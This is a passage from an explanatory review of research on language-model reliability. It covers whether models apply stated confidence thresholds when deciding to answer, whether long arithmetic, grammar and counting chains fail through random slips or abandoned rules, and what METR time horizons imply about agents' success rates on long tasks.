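Training might teach small models to follow thresholds if they don't do so on request. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, each with an estimate of how likely the model's answer was to be right. The training examples gave the model's answer when that estimate was above the stated threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The only thresholds in the training prompts were 0.5 and 0.9, and some prompts had no threshold or forbade abstaining.

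The trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, whereas a model that had learned to apply the threshold would answer more at 0.3. It seems to have learned how often to answer at each of the two familiar thresholds, but not that a lower threshold means answering more.

Moon suspected that two thresholds were too few, especially since only 3.3% of the training examples with a threshold of 0.9 called for an answer. A second version, trained on four thresholds, did much better. The table gives the share of questions each version answered and the share an ordinary program would answer by applying the threshold to the same kind of estimate used in training.

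| Threshold | Trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Threshold applied by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.4 | not tested | 54% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.7 | not tested | 7% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The second version answered fewer questions almost every time the threshold rose, including at unseen thresholds. It made contradictory decisions on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. At the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it scored better than a model that always abstains.

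It still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. At each unseen threshold, the model's decisions were supposed to agree more closely with the program's decisions at that threshold than with its decisions at the neighbouring trained ones, but they never did. At 0.6, for instance, the model answered 19% of questions, which is closer to the program's 18% at 0.7 than to its 27% at 0.6. But the test is strict, and Moon says it checks whether the model reproduced the training rule, not whether it complied with the threshold. A model that was more cautious than the program about its own answers could follow every threshold and still fail.

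Changes of wording disrupted the behaviour more. When the prompt for the two-threshold version began with "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions it answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to 93–94%. The four-threshold version also answered 93% with this request in the prompt. When Moon expressed the threshold as a penalty, both versions answered between about a third and two fifths of the questions, and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew. A request for brevity has no bearing on whether an answer is likely to be right, so a model that had learned to compare its confidence with a threshold should have been largely unaffected. Training seems to have tied the new behaviour to one particular wording, as the shortcut view would predict.

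Moon got a better result with Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same two thresholds. At 0.75, a threshold not used in training, its score rose from −0.054 to +0.088 (always abstaining would score 0). One possible reason is that it could answer more of the questions, so 29% of its training examples at 0.9 called for an answer, rather than almost none. Qwen2.5-7B was also better at choosing which questions to answer when it was trained on its own record of right and wrong answers than on another model's. For OLMo 3, the source of the record made no difference, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it could answer.

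The Qwen result and the four-threshold result each come from a single training run, and the four-threshold version also had 50% more examples than the first. Moon tried only one fine-tuning method for these decisions, so the failures don't show that training cannot teach a model to follow thresholds.

### Leaving the comparison to a program

The table's last column comes from a simpler arrangement. The model answers every question. In a new conversation, it sees its answer and labels it "true" or "false", and the probability it gives to "true" serves as a raw confidence score. A program then converts this score to a realistic probability. This step, called recalibration, uses the model's answers to questions with known answers. If 70% of the model's answers with a certain raw score were right, the program treats that score as 70%. It then compares this probability with the threshold.

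This arrangement follows the threshold by design, because a program can't answer more questions as the threshold rises. Whether it earns more points depends on the quality of the estimates. On the 12 checkpoints, with recalibration based on the same questions, it answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 it answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 0.9 it answered 4% and got 89% right.

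At a threshold of 0.5, the program clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line, by an average of 0.067 points per question. There was no clear difference at 0.75, and at 0.9 the program's advantage was only 0.006. There was little to gain at 0.9, where even knowing exactly which answers were right would have earned only 0.047 points per question more than never answering. Moon also found no clear sign that the program chose better questions to answer than the models did under the "I abstain" prompt, so its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more of them.

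The conversion doesn't transfer well between kinds of question. When Moon based it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. When the datasets were swapped, the program was too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5. A raw score that usually indicates a right answer in general trivia may be a much weaker sign of one for questions about obscure people and places. Without the conversion, the program did even worse, falling well below always abstaining at 0.75.

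These results apply to open models with 3 to 32 billion weights answering short factual questions. Moon tested different thresholds using only one basic wording, with and without the added line. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, so the findings may not extend to frontier models.

### Confidence and thresholds in stronger models

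Larger models seem to have a usable sense of their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They first measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57%. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or subject did. Although it was given no threshold, it behaved as if it had one at about 77% confidence, with a gradual shift from abstaining to answering around that point.

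Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence caused the abstentions by altering it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They measured how the model's activations differed between questions it was more and less confident about, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and on 7% when they raised it the most. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like an estimate of its own accuracy to decide whether to answer.

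Using a confidence estimate is different from applying a threshold given in a prompt. In their last experiment, the researchers told the models to judge privately how likely they were to be right and to answer only above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The models adjusted how often they abstained to suit the threshold, but not accurately. As Moon points out, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model following that threshold should have answered every question. However, the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have made abstaining attractive at any threshold.

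The wording of the prompt mattered here as well. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This is a reasonable way to study confidence, but Gemma's result therefore shows what the model can do with a favourable prompt, not what a user should expect.

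The best results for stated thresholds come from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which used 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and decided whether to vote a player out. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

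Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether the patient had the disease, and one asked for a plain decision. The other 12 expressed four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three ways each:

- as a direct instruction, for example to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- as a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
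- as a cost, where missing a sick patient is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

By the formula for bets, all three examples imply the same threshold of 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number, z, that could account for a model's answers to all 16 prompts about a case. They treat z as the model's degree of belief and fix its scale so that it matches, on average, the probability the model states. For each decision prompt, they fitted the formula

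log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability x is ln(x / (1 − x)). The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is zero, and the value of z at that point is the threshold it is really using. The number β measures how sharply it switches.

Suppose a model is told to screen patients whose risk is above 10%, but its fitted threshold is 20% and β is 2. It would screen 16% of patients whose risk it estimates at 10%, half of those at 20%, and 80% of those at one third. Its decisions would vary systematically with estimated risk, but around a threshold of 20% instead of the 10% it was given.

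For the most capable of the nine models, one number per case was enough to predict most of the answers. When the researchers predicted all the decisions from the stated probabilities, or the reverse, they ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate for subject areas and ways of expressing the threshold that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. The weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

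Of the three models whose fitted thresholds Smolin and Wilder show, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also used different thresholds when the prompt expressed the same problem differently, and often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. That consistency is hard to explain if a strong model merely associates phrases with decisions, because instructions, bets and costs share little wording and have only the implied threshold in common.

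The fitted thresholds show that a model's decisions agree with its own stated probabilities, but not that those probabilities are accurate. A model that estimates 30% whenever the true probability is 10% could apply every threshold correctly and still screen far too many patients.

### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than they appear to. The small models in both main experiments followed thresholds poorly, and in Smolin and Wilder's study the fit improved as models got stronger. GPT-4o, an older model that is middling by current standards, responded to the threshold but applied it at the wrong point. Differences in strength alone could explain much of the contrast between Moon's checkpoints and GPT-5.6 Terra.

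But the experiments also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested those differences one at a time. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before choosing, whereas Moon's prompts mostly asked for an answer directly. Moon also tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions. It abstained on 35% at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, a difference well within chance, so reasoning was evidently not enough to make a small model apply the threshold. Reasoning may help stronger models. Moon cites work by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better choices when the prompt split the decision into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

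The tasks also differ in that a model screening a patient chooses between two listed options and judges something outside itself, while a model deciding whether to answer a trivia question has to judge its own memory. Abstaining goes against most of the model's training, which rewards giving an answer. Deciding whether to answer was harder for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which responded to a threshold when Moon supplied the probability but hardly at all when they were answering questions themselves.

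The thresholds don't overlap either. Smolin and Wilder's highest was 33.3%, and the lowest nonzero threshold in Moon's main tests was 50%. Low thresholds test whether a model will act on a modest suspicion, while high ones test whether it will withhold an answer that is probably right. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results at low thresholds therefore don't establish that it would withhold answers at 75% or 90%.

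Kalai and colleagues' scores depend on both the accuracy of a model's confidence estimates and its use of the threshold, while Smolin and Wilder measure only its use of the threshold. Both sets of results could be right about frontier models, which may apply the threshold correctly but start from estimates that are too high. In that case, a negative score at a threshold of 0.9 would be weak evidence about whether a model follows the rule, and the remedy would be better estimates, which training that rewards calibrated confidence aims to produce.

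To test whether a frontier model applies a threshold it is given, researchers can ask it how likely its answer is to be right and whether it will give that answer at a threshold of 75% or 90%, then check whether the two responses agree. Some evidence suggests that models do not apply the threshold well. According to Moon, a study called RiskEval found that models abstained almost equally often whatever the stated penalty, and that their scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. This improvement shows that the models were not making full use of their own confidence estimates.

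### Cut-offs on relevance

Applying a cut-off for including papers depends on the same two things, estimating relevance and comparing the estimate with the cut-off. The estimates can be wrong in two ways, which affect a cut-off differently. Some models rate too many documents as relevant, and some are influenced by words that match the query.

If a model overrates every paper by a similar amount, it still ranks the papers in roughly the right order, but the cut-off falls in the wrong place. For example, if only half the papers the model rates at 70% are relevant, but 70% of those it rates at 85% are, a user who wants a 70% cut-off can set it at 85%. Finding the right figure requires a set of papers that someone has checked by hand. In Moon's trivia experiment, at a threshold of 0.75, the model still scored below always abstaining after recalibration with 100 labelled questions, but scored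 above it with 200. The poor transfer between TriviaQA and PopQA suggests that the checked papers should come from the same search as the rest.

Word matching is harder to correct because it changes how papers are ranked. If a model gives 80% to a study that only mentions jet lag and 40% to a real trial that never uses the phrase, no cut-off can admit the trial and exclude the study. Recalibration doesn't help, since it never moves a lower-scoring paper above a higher-scoring one. The user would need a better estimate, from another model or from a prompt that makes the model look for something other than the words.

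A model that applies a threshold correctly can still treat the same paper differently from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and state a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a model gives a paper 72% after one piece of reasoning and 66% after another, the paper will pass a 70% cut-off on some runs and fail it on others. Averaging several estimates before applying the cut-off would reduce this effect but would require more calls to the model.

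## Whether long chains fail through random slips or abandoned rules

Random slips and abandoned rules can both make the final total of a long task wrong, but they should produce different errors in the intermediate steps.

| | Random slips | Missing or abandoned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Position of errors | Scattered | At particular steps, or at every step after a certain point |
| Second attempt | Errors fall elsewhere | The same errors return |
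| Kind of error | Varied | Mostly one kind |
| Steps after an error | Correct for the values the model has | Wrong, skipped or replaced by a guess |
| Amount of work | Grows with the task | Levels off or shrinks |

A majority vote over several attempts should remove most random slips, although some steps stay wrong even under voting. The contrast between slips and abandoned rules is not perfectly sharp, because self-conditioning can make slips cluster. To judge the steps after an error, researchers also need to measure step accuracy, because later values will usually be wrong whether the model slipped or abandoned the rule.

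### Ninety-five steps of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures with every step written out, so the models had nothing to plan. The 55,000 examples ranged from 5 to 95 steps. Each example started with two numbers, S1 and S2, and each step combined two earlier values. The table shows a short procedure with S1 = 6 and S2 = 3, first done correctly and then with two different mistakes.

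| Step | Correct run | Run with a wrong product | Run with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 = S1 + S2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| S4 = S3 − S2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S6 = S5 × S3 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| S7 = S6 − S4 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The model got the wrong product by taking 2 × 9 to be 16, and the wrong value by multiplying by S4 instead of S3. The last step is correct in both runs, given the value before it. Each run therefore contains a single error, at the fourth of five steps.

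The models gave the right final answer to 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Ten of the models usually wrote out their steps, so Panda and colleagues could check them one by one. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step one.

That drop may look like a loss of the procedure, but a constant rate of slips would produce nearly the same figures. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the average share of an n-step procedure that it completes before its first error is

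(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

At p = 0.96, this comes to 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95. The observed 28% is slightly higher, so the drop does not show that the models got worse at single steps as the procedures grew. They may still have done so, because averaging over strong and weak models raises the figure for long procedures and could hide some decline.

Most of the first errors also look like slips. In procedures that mixed all four operations, about 60% were arithmetic mistakes, though this category includes any error that fits no other. Many were small. The 24-billion-weight model Magistral-Small completed 52% of the average procedure before its first error when results could deviate by up to 0.1%, and 85% when they could deviate by up to 1%. Only 2% to 6% of first errors came from using the wrong operation, and another 10% to 12% from skipping a step or stopping early. A model that had abandoned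 the procedure would probably have made more of these errors.

Length did change the mix of errors. Using the wrong value, swapping two values and skipping a step together made up 22.5% of first errors in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. The look-back test examined this difficulty directly by varying how far back a step's values could come from. At a look-back of 1, each step uses only S2 and the latest result. At a look-back of 7, a step can use any of the last seven results. The last step of the worked example needs a look-back of 3 because it uses S4 to calculate S7.

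When the models showed their steps, raising the look-back from 1 to 7 reduced correct answers from 32% to 22%. Using a wrong value accounted for 15% of first errors at a look-back of 1 and about 23% at 2, then changed little. A model that multiplies correctly but picks up the wrong number is still following the procedure, so these errors seem closer to slips than to an abandoned rule.

Longer procedures can also produce larger numbers, which reached about 10¹⁹⁰ in the multiplication tests. But when every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so number size doesn't explain the whole decline. The study ran each example once, so it cannot show whether errors recur on a second attempt.

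### Missing steps and missing answers

Panda and colleagues also found signs of early stopping. About 39% of the outputs showed fewer steps than the procedure contained, which the paper calls under-execution. This was more common in longer procedures. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with the full number of steps fell by 54 percentage points as procedures lengthened from 5 to 95 steps.

However, the number of steps a model writes out is a poor guide to what it did. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, got 60% of answers right but showed intermediate values in only 15.5% of its outputs. It often gave the answer almost at once, so a lack of written steps does not mean that a model left out the calculation. Some other models copied the procedure line by line without calculating anything. Among outputs with the full number of steps, only 37% had every step right.

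Missing answers are a separate problem. The models were supposed to put the final answer between two tags, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. An output limit is an unlikely cause, since the models could write more than 32,000 tokens and got a second run with more room if they ran out without answering. Formatting explains part of the problem, since missing answers made up 29% of wrong answers even at 5 steps, where length is very unlikely to have been the difficulty. At 95 steps, they made up 43%. The instructions were also contradictory, requiring the models to show every step and to output nothing but the tagged answer.

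Formatting hurt some models far more than others. When every step that Sarvam-30B wrote was right, its tagged answer was right only 45% of the time, compared with 99% for Kimi-K2.5. In one example, Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 42, the number the prompt had used to illustrate the answer format. In another, Mistral-7B answered 12, then worked through the steps correctly to reach 8, and finally repeated 12. Both models got 2% or less of their answers right overall, but not all of those failures were arithmetic errors.

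For seven of the models, 12% to 20% of the runs reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Dziri and colleagues saw the same pattern in multiplication, where it suggested that models were using shortcuts, but here there are more ordinary explanations. At larger look-backs, some steps produce a value that no later step uses, so a mistake there doesn't affect the answer. A model may also correct a mistake, but the checker still counts that step as wrong because it records only the first value the model writes for it.

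The strongest models did much better than the average over all 15. On the simplest tests, with starting numbers between 0 and 1 and a look-back of 1, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99% of runs of up to 95 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, did so in 31%. At least one large open model can therefore follow an explicit procedure for 95 steps with very few slips if the arithmetic is manageable.

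### From derivation to guesswork

The arithmetic procedures specify exactly what the model should do next. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with equally explicit rules, but the model has to work out which ones to apply. It receives a list of replacement rules, called a grammar, and has to decide whether the grammar can produce a given string of made-up words.

Suppose S can become A B, A can become C D, and B can become E F, while C, D, E and F can become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72. Starting from S, these rules can produce only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72". The 200 grammars in the test had up to 500 rules for replacing one symbol with two, and the strings had up to 50 words. The model therefore had to try different ways of splitting a string and check whether the rules allowed each part.

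Most of the eight models did well with small grammars and short strings. As the grammars approached 500 rules, all of them fell to or below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored highest overall, at 70%, compared with 59% for o4-mini and 54% for GPT-4.1.

Petty and colleagues used two kinds of evidence to show that the models had changed their approach. First, they had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. Reasoning counted as rule-based if it derived the whole string or properly showed that the string could not be derived, and as heuristic if it relied on features such as the string's length. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' on 83% of 62 test cases. The share of rule-based reasoning peaked at short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer.

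Second, they measured how much the models wrote. With any method that always works, doubling the length of a string should at least triple the number of reasoning steps, and with the standard algorithm it multiplies the work by eight. But the models wrote the most for fairly short strings, using only about a tenth of their output limit, and wrote less as the strings grew longer. Their output peaked at about the string length where rule-based reasoning began to disappear. Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar decline in reasoning near the point of collapse on their puzzles.

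The heuristics were often poor. In one case, a small DeepSeek model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string did not contain the word t27, which was not in the grammar either. Other failures looked more like slips. A model would start a valid derivation, then draw a wrong conclusion or get distracted by an irrelevant rule.

The evidence for a switch to guessing is good but limited for the GPT-4.1 models. The strict classification counted a long attempt at a derivation as heuristic if it ended in a guess, so the figures don't show how early a model abandoned the procedure. For o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI keeps hidden, Petty and colleagues inferred the switch from the amount of text alone. Some strings can be ruled out quickly, without the computation a method needs in the worst case, but accuracy fell, and valid quick rejections would have kept it high.

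Each model's wrong answers were also mostly in one direction. GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings. Slips could explain that, because a model that overlooks one rule will miss a derivation that exists. Slips are much less likely to explain why GPT-4.1-nano answered "yes" to nearly all of the 50-word strings, because a "yes" requires a complete derivation, which random mistakes would rarely produce.

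The difference between the two tasks may explain why models mostly made slips in arithmetic but guessed in the grammar task. A model that loses its place in a list of steps can read the next step and continue. With a large grammar, it has to track many partial derivations, and a plausible guess takes far less text.

### Losing count

Counting requires no search or difficult arithmetic. In May 2026, Dai and Fan published *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, which tested 126 model variants by asking how many times a letter appeared in sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and lengthening the sequences until the models failed. They concluded that models don't apply a rule of adding one for each letter. They proposed that models instead have a limited supply of internal states, like fingers to count on, and start guessing when these run out.

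The revised version of the study, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, covers 205 models and is more cautious. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it usually fails to give the exact number. The median was 50 letters. The highest was 627, by Claude Opus 4 with reasoning turned on, and the other capacities included:

- 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash;
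- 317 for Claude Fable 5;
- 179 for Claude Opus 5 without reasoning and 132 with it;
- 94 for GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning and 96 with it.

These numbers depend heavily on the definition. The first version put Claude Opus 4 at 2,176, because it accepted an average error of up to 5%, or about 100 letters in a sequence of 2,000.

Below the limit, errors look like slips. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave at least one exact answer at a length beyond its first mistake. Near the limit, accuracy drops far too steeply for independent slips to explain. In repeated tests, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 letters and at most 20% of the time by 345. If each letter carried the same small risk of a slip, accuracy would not fall from 80% to 20% until the sequence was 7.2 times as long (ln 0.2 / ln 0.8), or about 2,260 letters. Under the simple form of Raju and Netrapalli's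 formula for accumulating imprecision, the sequence would still have to be 2.7 times as long.

Dai and Fan tested ten models five times each near the length at which errors became common. That length was fairly stable for each model, but whether a model was right at a particular length varied about as much as chance would predict, so the individual errors were random.

The wrong answers beyond the limit followed patterns. Many were round numbers that had little to do with the true count, which suggests guessing. But 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually right. A model that was guessing would not get the last digit right so often. It seems to have kept counting but lost a hundred, perhaps by skipping a group in its reasoning text. This is evidence against the first version's claim that exact counting turns into guessing.

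How far Claude Sonnet 5 could count also depended on the symbols. It could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. The rule is the same in both cases, so the model's method must depend on what the sequence looks like. Researchers found similar methods for addition in general-purpose models. Those methods work within a certain range and fail outside it.

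Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median capacity, although it used 224 times as many tokens. This is probably because the letters are identical, so a model can write "40 so far" but can't tie that note to a particular letter. Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy a sequence without counting it, and both failed after a few hundred letters. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of position rather than knowing how to count.

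Reasoning helped much more when the model had something to refer to. When the task was to follow four objects through a series of swaps, reasoning increased the number of swaps models could follow, typically by a factor of 4.6, in 12 of 13 cases. Papers in a literature review have titles and authors, so a model that loses track after 50 identical letters won't necessarily lose track after 50 papers.

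Dai and Fan ruled out output problems more carefully than the other researchers. Quadrupling the output limit for models that had run out of room added only about a dozen letters to their typical capacity. Asking for the answer in words instead of digits left capacity about the same. But one of these tests shows how easily an output limit can be mistaken for a failure to count. With room for only 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting until it was cut off, and appeared to fail at 39 to 65 letters. With room for 8,192 tokens, it reached at least 320.

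Answer-format errors can mislead in a similar way. The supplement to the first version of Dai and Fan's *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models* describes a collapse in instruction-following beyond the limit, citing the roughly 5% of all replies that contained something other than a single number. But more than half of those replies counted step by step or explained the count, which disobeys the instruction to give only a number but is a sensible way to carry out the procedure.

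### Evidence from the strongest models

The counting limit is the only one of these findings that has been repeated on leading commercial models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's models were tested on RELIC in April and May 2025, and nobody has reported whether newer ones also switch to guessing on large grammars. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial frontier models. None of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which applied invented rules fairly well in ICLWorld.

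It is also unclear whether counting capacity improves predictions of how long a task a model can complete. Dai and Fan found that the two were correlated across 24 models, even after controlling for general capability, using task lengths estimated by the evaluation organisation METR. They do not claim that an agent needs to count well. Newer models also don't consistently count further than older ones. Claude Fable 5 reached only about half the capacity of the older Claude Opus 4.

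When a model also has to choose its own steps, it can make systematic early errors without breaking any rule. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes agents in fully predictable environments that made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered. They did considerably better when made to look ahead and compare whole sequences of steps, which suggests that the errors came from poor planning rather than random slips.

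Telling these failures apart in real work requires finding the first wrong step, and current models are not good at that. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first wrong step in a failed run. On software engineering tasks, the two open models found the exact step less than 20% of the time, and the commercial models struggled as well. The task was harder on longer runs.

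## Whether the weakness shows in long real-world tasks

Researchers can check every step of an arithmetic chain or counting test. In real work, they can usually judge only the finished product, so it is easier to tell how often models complete long jobs than why they fail.

### Evidence that models can sustain long work

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people as they attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best agent's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling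 about every 3.6 months.

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The people used for comparison start without background knowledge of the project, so someone who already worked on it might need much less time.

The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to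 62 hours.

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge an agent's result at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index covers the whole job, including planning and quality, so an agent can fail a project by breaking one of the client's instructions or by following them all but producing mediocre work.

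In the most striking result, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The check would have failed if a single step were invalid, so AI can clearly produce a long chain of reasoning without errors.

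But a sound proof doesn't show that the model took each step reliably on its own, because the finished proof would look the same if a checker had rejected the wrong steps and the model had redone them. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and has to write a proof of 1,000 steps. Without a checker, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker rejected each wrong step and the model retried it until it was right, the model would finish after about 1,010 steps, including retries.

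### What a 27-hour horizon implies about reliability

Few people would hand over a job that has a 50% chance of failing. The constant risk of failure per minute that Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* gives a way to work out the task length at which an agent reaches a higher success rate. If T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then the length at which it succeeds with probability p is

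t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. At a 99% success rate, the ratio of the logarithms is about 0.0145, so a horizon of 27 hours (1,620 minutes) shrinks to about 23 minutes.

The proposal fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success, which under the proposal implies 19 minutes at 80%, and METR estimated 15 minutes. The proposal also explained why an agent that completes a day's work half the time can't do two days' work just by carrying on, because its chance of success falls to 25%.

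Newer analysis doesn't support a constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal in February 2026 after seeing METR's data fitted to a more flexible curve:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, but when k is below 1 it starts high and falls as the task continues. Every model's k was significantly below 1, and most were around 0.6. Compared with a constant rate, this means more failures on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and fewer on longer ones. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon.

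| Success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The last column is only an illustration, because the value of k comes from older models. It is also unclear whether the curve with k is the right one. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR publishes no 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

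Even the 50% figure depends on how models do on very short tasks. METR (2026) found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which flattens the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. People also fail trivial tasks, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 of them according to research METR mentions, so a 99% standard is demanding for anyone who works without checks.

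In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another departure from a constant failure rate per minute of task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. If the failure rate were constant, a model that completed 99% of two-minute tasks would complete only 86% of 30-minute ones.

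Repeated attempts at the same task are more useful for finding out why models fail. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same failure rate on every task, all six attempts would end the same way at most 7% of the time, compared with the roughly two-thirds that METR observed.

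Random slips therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's failures. It failed certain tasks on every attempt, and may have lacked a skill, misread the goal in the same way each time, or met a fault in the task itself. A constant failure rate could still hold within each task, as Ord pointed out in 2025, but the rates would have to differ enormously between tasks of the same length. A single half-life for each model would then poorly predict its success on any particular task.

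Time horizons also don't cover much of the work in which a model has to keep to one rule. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could easily divide them up. By the same reasoning, screening 200 papers on melatonin at three minutes each is a three-minute task done 200 times, not a ten-hour task. If the 27-hour figure applied to such work, a constant failure rate would give a 77% chance of judging all 200 papers correctly, while the curve with k = 0.6 would give about 4%. The researcher therefore can't decide from the horizon alone whether to trust the model with her papers.

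### Consistency on easy questions

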